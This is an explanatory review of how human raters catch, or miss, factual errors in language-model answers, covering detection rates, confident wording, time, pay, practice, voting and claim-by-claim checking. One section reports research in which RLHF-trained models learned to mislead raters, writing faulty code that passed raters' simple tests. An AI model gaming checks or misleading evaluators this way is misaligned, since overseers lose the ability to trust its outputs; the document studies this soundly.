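# Tools and procedures that help human raters catch factual errors in model outputs

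## How raters judge model answers and why factual errors get past them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent answers that contain false statements. Developers and researchers rely on raters, people who judge the quality or truth of a model's output, usually for pay. Many papers call them "annotators" or "crowdworkers". Raters miss many factual errors, and researchers have tried to help them with aids such as extra time, search results, and critiques written by another AI system. To judge whether an aid works, researchers need to know how well raters do without it and how to measure their performance.

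### What happens to a rating

Some raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Others score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or mark particular flaws in it. Volunteers also compare answers on public websites known as arenas. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from visitors who typed a question and then voted on the answers from two anonymous models with web search. Such voters know what they wanted from an answer but may well not know whether it is true.

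Developers usually use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. If raters like confident answers whether or not those answers are correct, training pushes the language model towards confident answers.

Researchers also use human ratings to test automatic judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of language models. These judges are increasingly common because human rating is slow. To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones, which they treat as correct and call reference (or "gold") labels. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with 11 models, 20 datasets and more than 70,000 items. They advise checking any judge against human labels for the task at hand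 before using it.

Researchers can use human labels to improve a model judge as well as to test it. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves and reworded the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched their labels more closely. They then compared how well several judges agreed with human labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agreed best but cost too much to run on everything, so they used the Chinese model Kimi.

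Scoring a model judge by its agreement with human raters does not reveal errors that the raters themselves miss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a judge's high agreement with human answers means nothing if those answers are invalid. In the audit *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as judge, flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted as supported. The researchers attributed this to the model applying a stricter standard to borderline claims, but all 12 still lower the judge's agreement score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share, so a weakness common to judge and readers does not count as bias.

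### Why accuracy is the wrong number

If 20 of 100 statements from a chatbot's answers are false, a rater who marks all 100 true is 80% accurate but catches none of the errors.

Two other measures separate the cases. The detection rate is the share of false statements that a rater marks as false. The false alarm rate is the share of true statements that a rater marks as false. Here are three invented raters, all with the same accuracy:

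| Rater | False statements caught (of 20) | True statements marked false (of 80) | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Cal | 20 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 25% |

If a share *p* of the statements is false, and a rater has detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*, then

accuracy = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

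The rarer the errors, the less *D* affects accuracy. With 5 false statements in 100, Ann's accuracy would be 95%. So as models improve, accuracy increasingly overstates how well inattentive raters perform.

If Ann's verdicts become the reference labels for testing automatic judges, a judge that marks everything true agrees with her on all 100 statements. A flawless judge, which marks only the 20 false statements as false, agrees with her on 80, and its 20 correct detections are counted as false alarms. If Ben's labels are used instead, the flawless judge still agrees on 80. In a true-or-false task, a flawless judge's agreement with any rater equals that rater's accuracy, so another judge can score higher only by reproducing some of the rater's mistakes.

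When raters have help from an AI assistant, over-reliance means doing worse with the assistant than without it on items that the assistant gets wrong. Under-reliance means still misjudging items that the assistant gets right. Suppose the assistant judges 100 statements and gets 10 wrong. If raters judge 6 of those 10 correctly on their own but only 3 when they see the assistant's verdicts, the loss of 3 is over-reliance. If assisted raters also misjudge 8 of the other 90, those 8 are under-reliance.

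Measuring over-reliance in this sense takes a comparison group of raters without the assistant. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any case of following wrong AI advice, as Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) do in *When Should I Trust This?*

A rater's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed an error. In an experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly gave some of them a deceptive assistant instead. Accuracy dropped to around 20% among answers from people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, while self-reported confidence barely changed.

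### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave early evidence on how much raters miss. They first examined what an overall quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, self-contradiction and refusal to answer. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors lowered it far less.

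The researchers also mixed in some answers that were written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's facts less true. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affects every later judgment.

Their second experiment varied the tone. Before each prompt they placed a hidden instruction telling the model to sound uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple words, or technical ones; a baseline group had no such instruction. This gave 1,500 outputs from five models. Crowdworkers, who could not see the instruction, marked the errors, and their guidelines asked them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. A change of tone might also change how many errors a model really makes. So the authors annotated 300 outputs themselves, as "experts", to estimate the true rate. Leaving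 out refusals, the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error were:

| Tone instruction | Crowdworkers | Experts | Rough ceiling on the crowd's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, which give the shares of outputs flagged but don't match crowd and expert verdicts on each output. They therefore can't give the true detection rate, only an upper limit. Even if every output the crowd flagged really was wrong, the crowd caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary outputs and about a tenth in assertive ones.

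The crowd also marked errors in more of the uncertain outputs than the assertive ones, whereas the experts found errors about twice as often in the assertive ones. The authors attribute the experts' lower error count for uncertain outputs to the fact that cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Anyone using the crowd's ratings to choose the most factual tone would have picked the assertive one, where the experts found errors in about a quarter of the outputs.

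The exact numbers call for some caution because the 300 expert annotations are spread over five conditions, about 60 each. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is therefore a difference of roughly two outputs, which is no evidence that an assertive tone makes models less truthful. The gap between crowd and experts is much too large to be explained by the small sample, and the link with tone appeared again when the researchers grouped outputs by how assertive a separate set of raters found them.

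### What later work adds

The models in that study were small and error-prone by today's standards, so its rates will not carry over, but presentation still affects how people judge answers. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation and asked them to rate the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The wrong answers contained clear errors. One calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass, another advised watering a snake plant every day, and a third gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Among participants who saw some signal of the chatbot's confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, a gap about as large as the one between correct and wrong answers. These participants were ordinary chatbot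 users giving their impressions, so paid raters with instructions to check the answers should do better.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading alone. It used a statistic called AUC, which is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' standard explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

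Confident wording is an unreliable cue for raters because models sometimes use it when they are wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to express their certainty in five languages. Of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o worded with strong certainty, 15% were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Polished wording also seems to make text more credible, independently of how confident it sounds. In an experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found texts about artificial sweeteners more credible after AI systems had passed them along repeatedly, whether the original was hedged or assertive.

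Arena votes suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Miroyan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their votes, in which a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 and the number of citations 0.209. They also had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim in a sample of about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones 0.273. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found in *What Wins a Vote?* that bold type, length and a varied vocabulary were all associated with winning in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

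None of these votes measures whether an answer is true, and a well-formatted answer may be better. Zilinskas and colleagues tested that possibility by adjusting the ranking for formatting and comparing it with independent tests of ability. The adjusted ranking matched those tests no better than the original ranking did. Answer quality is a less likely explanation for the result on irrelevant citations, because a link that does not support its claim is of little use to the reader, but that result is also a correlation.

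Some raters are less swayed by length and citation count than others. On SciArena, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claim (*SciArena*, 2025), and length mattered less than half as much as on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that researchers leaned slightly against answers with more citations but favoured a wider spread of sources. These raters knew the subject and could open the sources, but the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

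### Random mistakes and shared bias

An obvious remedy is to ask more people. It works against one kind of mistake and fails against another. Write the score that rater *i* gives an answer as

score = *t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ,

where *t* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is a lean that all raters share, and *e*ᵢ is the rater's own slip, which averages out to zero over many raters. If the slips are independent with standard deviation σ, the average over *n* raters still contains *t* + *b* in full, while the slips shrink to σ/√*n*. With 100 raters the noise falls to a tenth of its size. The shared lean stays exactly where it was, and a weakness for confident prose belongs to *b*.

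With true-or-false verdicts, averaging can make a group miss more errors than its individual raters do. Suppose five raters work independently and the majority decides. If each catches 60% of the false statements, the majority catches 68%. If each catches 30%, the majority catches only 16%, because usually only one or two raters notice an error and they are outvoted. Treating a statement as false whenever at least one rater flags it would raise the 30% to 83%, but it would also turn a false alarm rate of 5% per rater into 23% for the group. Hosking and colleagues combined several raters' verdicts on each output by taking the most common one, so a rater may have noticed some of the errors that the combined verdicts missed. Real raters are also not independent, since a falsehood convincing enough to fool one of them will tend to fool the others.

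Agreement between raters cannot reveal a bias they share, though researchers often treat it as proof of quality. Two raters who mark every answer true, for example, would agree on every item. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 between two sets of human labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and says this confirms that the judgments are reliable. The figure shows only that random error was small.

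Agreement between people and automatic judges raises the same doubt. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports human ratings of ten models that correlate at 0.78 with the length of the models' answers. The two benchmarks that correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.95 and 0.85, both use a language model as judge. People and automatic judges may both recognise good answers, or both may favour long ones; ten models are too few to tell. Bavaresco and colleagues found that on graded tasks every model they tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features.

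In *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgments from non-experts on whether public statements were true, and found that these judgments often matched those of professional fact-checkers. But he treats the non-experts' cognitive biases as a separate problem that needs its own countermeasures.

### Knowing which statements are false

Nobody can compute a detection rate without knowing which statements are false. Researchers have two main ways to find out.

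One way to test raters is to plant errors. A researcher takes a text believed to be correct, inserts a false statement, and records where it is, so the right verdict is known in advance. Planting errors also helps separate the effect of truth from that of style. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested judges on pairs of factual and false answers. It also showed them the same factual answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful. A consistent preference between two identical answers can only come from the formatting or the order.

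Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make unprompted. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports that people wrote every error in an earlier dataset, BUMP, because model-written ones were systematically different. The paper's own blind comparison of AI-written and expert-written errors is more reassuring, since 82.5% of evaluations ended in a tie, but only two evaluators took part.

Detection scores can depend heavily on how the test errors were made. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), an automatic detector picked out the false answer in 88–97% of pairs from HaluEval, a benchmark of model-written falsehoods, but in only 69–78% of pairs where people had written the falsehood. New model-written falsehoods were about as hard to detect as the human-written ones, so the higher scores seem to come from that benchmark rather than from machine authorship in general.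 Human raters could face the same problem, though the study's rates are for a program. The supposedly correct text around a planted error may also contain a mistake, and a rater who flags it will be marked as raising a false alarm.

The other way is to collect real model answers and let better-trained raters, with more time or knowledge, decide what is false. The errors are genuine, but the labels may be wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* cites a check on the TRUE benchmark, where researchers re-examined 80 examples that all three of the best automatic metrics had apparently got wrong. In 35 of them, the human label was wrong. Those were the hardest cases, so the figure doesn't show how often labels are wrong in general, but a test of raters or judges most needs correct labels in hard cases. Hosking and colleagues served as their own experts, and they concede that their labels are not strictly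 unbiased.

Suppose trained raters find only 15 of the 20 false statements among the 100, and their labels are used as the answer key. A rater who finds the same 15 gets a perfect score, while one who finds all 20 is marked as having five false alarms. If the trained raters missed those five because they also trusted confident prose, the errors that everyone misses are not counted, so the crowd's detection rate looks better than it is.

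## More time, more pay, more practice and more raters

The most obvious ways to help raters don't involve AI. A developer can give them more time to check each answer, pay them for being right, keep them on the job until they get better at it, or have several people rate the same answer and take a vote.

### Minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested raters under time limits in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on raters' preferences. In one task, 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could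 write and run their own tests.

Both groups judged outputs from a small model before and after RLHF. RLHF barely made the models more correct, but it made the raters worse at judging their outputs. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one on human verdicts from the same kind of task and one on votes from a public arena.

| Task | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved | Detection rate |
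|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on task verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, trained on arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The detection rate here is 100% minus the share of wrong outputs that raters approved. It slightly overstates how well raters detected errors, because the scoring counts "I'm not sure" as a rejection. Even so, the raters in the first row were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models had about seven billion parameters and are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models.

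Time pressure was probably part of the problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which takes about a quarter of an hour to read. The raters used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they used 540 of their 600 seconds before RLHF and 558 after. But Wen and colleagues never varied the limits, so their experiment can't show how many more errors the raters would have caught with more time. Three to five people with no time limit answered each reading question, but their vote defined the correct answer, so it can't be used to measure how accurate an unhurried reader is.

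The programming results give some reason to doubt that more time would be enough. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The researchers therefore rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Afterwards, its faulty programs often passed every test that a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied even more on their tests. Ten more minutes of writing similar tests would probably not have exposed these faults.

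A three-minute limit was realistic at least when Google's Gemini chatbot was still called Bard. Bloomberg reported then that contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to rate an answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one task, they had to compare AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned in its instructions that such sentences may misrepresent the evidence or add things that are not in it, and a rater can find that kind of error only by reading the source. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers published by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, also covers time pressure and inadequate training.

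### Paying for correct verdicts

Commercial rating is not well paid. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers for Google, paid general raters starting at $16 an hour in 2025. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through staffing agencies took home about two-thirds of what their colleagues did. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi, which owns GlobalLogic, was responsible for the working conditions.

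Wen and colleagues paid their raters much more. Raters earned $3 for each correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for each wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes per question. They still approved at least 41% of the model's wrong answers, even before RLHF. The higher pay may have helped, but the study had no lower-paid group for comparison.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind did make that comparison in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people recruited through Prolific to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Participants used web search, and some groups also used an AI fact-checker. The reference labels came from three trained fact-checkers per sentence.

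In the bonus experiment, participants who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate. In other words, accurate raters doubled their pay. The published results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. These are the accuracy figures for raters who worked without the AI:

| Sentences | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
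| All 280 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Those the AI got right | 71.3% | about 70% |

The bottom right figure is calculated from the others. The overall gain of 1.6 points is well within what chance would produce (p = .302). The gain of 5.7 points on the sentences that the AI got wrong just passes the usual significance threshold (p = .049). Those sentences were also harder for people, so the bonus may have encouraged extra effort where it mattered most. This is weak evidence, though, because Jain and colleagues ran about eight tests on the bonus data, and with that many, a single result at .049 could easily be luck.

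The bonus may also have had less effect because its rules could reward raters for doing less. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of earning it if she rates six sentences and needs five correct, but only a 19% chance if she rates 25 and needs 20 correct. Participants did take longer over each sentence when offered a bonus, which could mean that they were being careful or that they had realized that rating fewer sentences could improve their chances.

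The bonus also didn't stop raters from over-relying on the AI. On sentences that the AI got wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts had a little under half the odds of being right that unassisted raters had when nobody got a bonus, and about a third when everybody did. By contrast, earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite had found that bonuses make people defer less to an AI. Showing raters search results and quotations without a verdict was the most useful kind of help, but the bonus reduced its benefit from 6 points to 3.5, and the 3.5-point benefit was not statistically significant.

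Rewarding correct verdicts can also tempt raters to get them from a chatbot. Wen and colleagues dropped trainees whose explanations read like ChatGPT's, and they disabled copying in the programming task to keep raters from pasting the code into a chatbot. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts had lost their jobs for using AI tools. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) attributes the story to the news site 404 Media.

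If some "unassisted" raters secretly ask a chatbot, any experiment that compares them with assisted raters no longer measures what help from an AI adds. Their labels may also contain the chatbot's mistakes, which nobody will know to look for.

### Practice

Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of participants in several waves. Between the first wave and a later one, the average accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% without any new tool, a much bigger change than the bonus produced. In the later wave, the AI's search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy.

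Practice is the natural explanation. Jain and colleagues favor it too, noting that members of the rater pool had also done factuality tasks for other teams in the meantime. But the raters also seem to have slowed down, from about 25 ratings an hour to about 13, so the cause may instead be the extra time they spent on each sentence. Both figures are uncertain. The later one averages assisted and unassisted runs. The earlier one is hard to reconcile with the size of the first wave, for which the researchers recruited 800 hours of rating and collected 5.32 ratings for each of 1,918 sentences. If the raters worked all 800 hours, they averaged only about 13 ratings an hour from the start. In that case they didn't slow down, and practice is the more likely cause.

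A third possibility is that people who keep returning to a task were better at it from the start. Soprano also found that judgments improved over time and that experience affected their quality, though the crowdworkers in that study judged public statements rather than AI answers.

It would also help to know whether the raters caught more errors. If most of the sentences were true, they could have gained those 7.6 points just by flagging fewer true sentences as false.

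Whatever the cause, a company can benefit from experience only if its raters stay. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by the time Fraizer's article appeared in May, after hundreds of layoffs. Managers told one remaining team to expect heavier workloads. Raters can also learn from each other, but after union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours. Its content moderators are not allowed to ask each other too many questions, although the company expects them to be 97% accurate.

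Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes full-time employees who do this work in their off-hours and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs. Some of them may know their subjects better than the average participant on Prolific, but people who do the work only temporarily have less time to gain practice.

### Majority votes

A majority vote among raters is the remaining option. In the first wave of the DeepMind study, the average rater was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text. The appendix gives 84.7% for what should be the same quantity. The difference is about 79 sentences, and the paper doesn't explain it. The main text counts a tie as a verdict of "inaccurate", so a different rule for ties could account for some of the gap, but that is a guess. Voting therefore raised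 accuracy by between 5.5 and 9.6 percentage points.

Either way, the gain is smaller than a simple probability calculation would suggest. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of judging any given sentence correctly, independently of one another, their majority would be right 90% of the time. The actual gain is most likely smaller because most people misjudge certain sentences.

Suppose that 80 of 100 sentences are easy, and each rater gets 90% of them right. The other 20 are deceptive, and each rater gets only 15% right. The average rater then scores 75%. A majority of five gets 99% of the easy sentences right but under 3% of the deceptive ones, for a total of about 80%. Going from five raters to fifty would add almost nothing. The real data may not follow this pattern exactly, but they do contain a hard group, the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, on which the majority was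 right only 71.3% of the time.

Votes are also expensive. If participants worked all the hours in the first wave, each of the 1,918 sentences took about 25 minutes of paid time. At GlobalLogic's starting wage, that is nearly $7 a sentence, or about $67 for a ten-sentence answer, before overheads. Using fewer votes saves money but loses some of the benefit. Sentences in the later wave averaged 3.61 ratings instead of more than five, so Jain and colleagues warn against comparing majority scores between the two waves.

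Voting is least useful against errors that a model has learned to make convincing, because the few raters who notice them are outvoted. In the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, raters caught 35% of the wrong answers after RLHF, and a majority vote of five such raters, judging independently, would catch only about 23%. Depending on the task and the training, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more mistakes after RLHF than before, so the lower average was not due to a few gullible people.

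## Splitting an answer into single claims

Raters who read a whole answer can miss an error, and a majority vote doesn't help if most of them miss it. Another approach is to split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact, and have raters check them one at a time.

### From a paragraph to a score

Take this invented answer:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, an inspiring achievement. She died in Paris in 1934.

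The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text. The second sentence contains two prizes, and the third contains a place and a year.
2. Make each claim understandable on its own, so that "She died in Paris" becomes "Marie Curie died in Paris".
3. Drop what nobody can check, here "an inspiring achievement".
4. Look for evidence on each claim, in an encyclopedia or on the web.
5. Label each claim according to whether the evidence supports it.
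6. Combine the labels into a score.

Five claims remain, and a good biography supports four of them. The claim about Paris is false, because Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. The most common score is factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%.

A stricter rule treats a sentence as false if any claim in it is false. Two of the three sentences pass, so the answer scores 67%. If the rule is applied to the whole answer, the answer fails.

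These scores differ more as the text gets longer. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors fall at random. A sentence with 4.4 claims then contains an error 20% of the time, and an answer with 35 claims contains one 83% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true gap is probably smaller, but error rates from two studies are still hard to compare if one counts claims and the other counts sentences.

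### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the procedure with *FActScore*, a paper named after their score. They asked three commercial systems to write biographies of 183 people. OpenAI's InstructGPT model proposed a list of atomic facts for each sentence, and human annotators revised it, splitting the facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

A second group of raters, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, then checked each fact against English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Each checker received all three systems' biographies of the same person together, which saved time.

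The work cost $4 per biography, at wages of $15 to $25 an hour. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, so each fact cost about 10 to 15 cents. If wages were the whole cost, that paid for roughly 14 to 37 seconds of work per fact. Two people labelled the same facts in a tenth of the sample, and they agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for the search-based system PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues found that about 70% of the disagreements were debatable, such as whether a man who commercialised the metal detector counts as an inventor, and another 21% were plain mistakes. These figures don't measure how many false facts both people accepted.

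A claim labeled "not supported" can still be true. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims about obscure people against the wider web and found that three were true.

Counting irrelevant facts can lower a score considerably. One sentence listing television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared yielded eight facts: four supported, two not supported, and two irrelevant. The irrelevant ones only stated that the two programmes from the unsupported facts were TV shows. The published scores are consistent only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so this sentence gets 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Excluding irrelevant facts would raise its score to 67% and PerplexityAI's overall score from 71.5% to about 85%.

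More careful checking costs far more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) spent about $7.50 per claim, at least 50 times as much as Min and colleagues. With an average of 11.3 claims per answer, that comes to about $85 per answer. Three professional annotators judged each of the 1,913 claims, which came from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The annotators could see the full answer and up to ten web pages from approved sites, and they recorded the passage they based each verdict on.

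Their rule for combining verdicts counts a claim as refuted if one annotator finds evidence against it and the other two find nothing either way, whereas a simple majority vote would overrule the one who found evidence. A majority decides only when some annotators call the claim supported and others call it refuted. Two further annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. But these two were given the passage that the original annotators had used, so their agreement is little evidence that it was the right passage.

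### What splitting does for human raters

The best evidence on human raters comes from summaries of long documents. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, compared two ways of rating whether 120 summaries were faithful to their sources. Under one method, three people each gave a summary a single score. Under the other, three people answered yes or no for every clause, and the share of yes answers became the score. Here is the average standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale:

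| Summaries | One score per summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

If the differences between raters were pure noise, the average score from about three whole-summary raters would be as steady as the score from one clause-by-clause rater. Some of this advantage is automatic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single overall impression. Closer agreement also doesn't show that raters caught more errors. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

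Krishna and colleagues also tried to save work by scoring each summary on a random half of its clauses. These scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, so roughly 89 to 94 of every 100 pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. This shortcut is reasonable for ranking systems but poor for finding errors, because a rater who judges half the clauses has a 50% chance of not being asked about a summary's only false clause. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may work badly on summaries with very few errors, though they considered this a minor concern in 2023, when errors were plentiful.

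A separate test with planted errors gives some idea of how well people detect errors clause by clause. Raters judged 50 clauses with a swapped name or a negation and 50 unaltered ones. Without source highlighting, they were right 93% of the time and took a median of 41 seconds per clause. Because half the clauses were false, this means raters caught at least 86% of the errors. Nobody looked for the same errors by reading whole summaries, so there is no detection rate to compare this with.

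The raters' skill clearly mattered. On a similar screening task, where guessing would give 50%, freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%, while workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all with good approval records, scored 62%. Pointing people to a single clause evidently isn't enough if they don't read the source carefully.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing splitting itself. In the experiment, 233 people judged complicated claims with advice from an AI system. Some worked through the claim part by part, with documents for each part, and others judged it in one step. Splitting did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading, apparently because people who had worked through the parts were more critical of the AI's conclusion. Splitting could also make them reject good advice. Results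 got worse when participants were also asked to assess how useful each document was, which the researchers attribute to mental load.

This experiment always combined splitting with AI advice. QABriefs, an earlier system cited in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), improved crowdworkers' accuracy by breaking a claim into questions, but it also gave them the answers. So none of these studies measures how much splitting alone raises a human rater's detection rate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) still lists it as an open question whether explanations for each part help professional fact-checkers or just give them more to think about.

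### Automatic checkers

For automatic checkers the experiment is easy to run, and the results are mixed. Hu and colleagues had several programs check the same texts whole and in parts. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of true texts that the checker passes:

| Texts | Checker | Whole | Split with FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% |
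| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weakest checker a little and hurt the stronger ones. The splitting method also matters. With VeriScore, a splitter that extracts fewer claims, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 67.3% on the ChatGPT answers.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. In simplified form,

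accuracy with splitting = *A* × (1 − *S*) × (1 − *R*),

where *A* is the checker's accuracy on short claims, *S* is the chance of a mistake in splitting, and *R* is the chance that one of the searches brings up misleading evidence. Without splitting, *S* disappears and *R* is smaller because there is only one search, but *A* is lower because the text is harder.

As an invented example, if *S* is 5% and splitting raises *R* from 5% to 15%, a weak checker that is right 60% of the time on long texts and 80% on short ones goes from 57% to 65%. A strong checker, right 85% and 92% of the time, falls from 81% to 74%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *S* and *R* separately, but they found that splitting became more useful as they made the texts longer, which the formula predicts.

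*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting answers into single claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and cost two to four times as much. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, splitting helped only when each part came with its own evidence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the best claim size depends on the checker.

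These figures can't be applied directly to people. In *DAHL* (2024), which tested biomedical answers, human annotators used neighbouring claims to work out what a vague one meant. The automatic checker processed each claim alone and might return no verdict on a sentence about "this patient". Skilled raters may gain little from splitting for the same reason that strong checkers gain little, but nobody has shown this.

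### Errors that splitting hides or creates

Claims lose context when they are taken out of an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A checker who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" may judge it false after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare. A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Given "Miller has been described as an architect", a checker may find a Miller who designs buildings and mark the claim true, when the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

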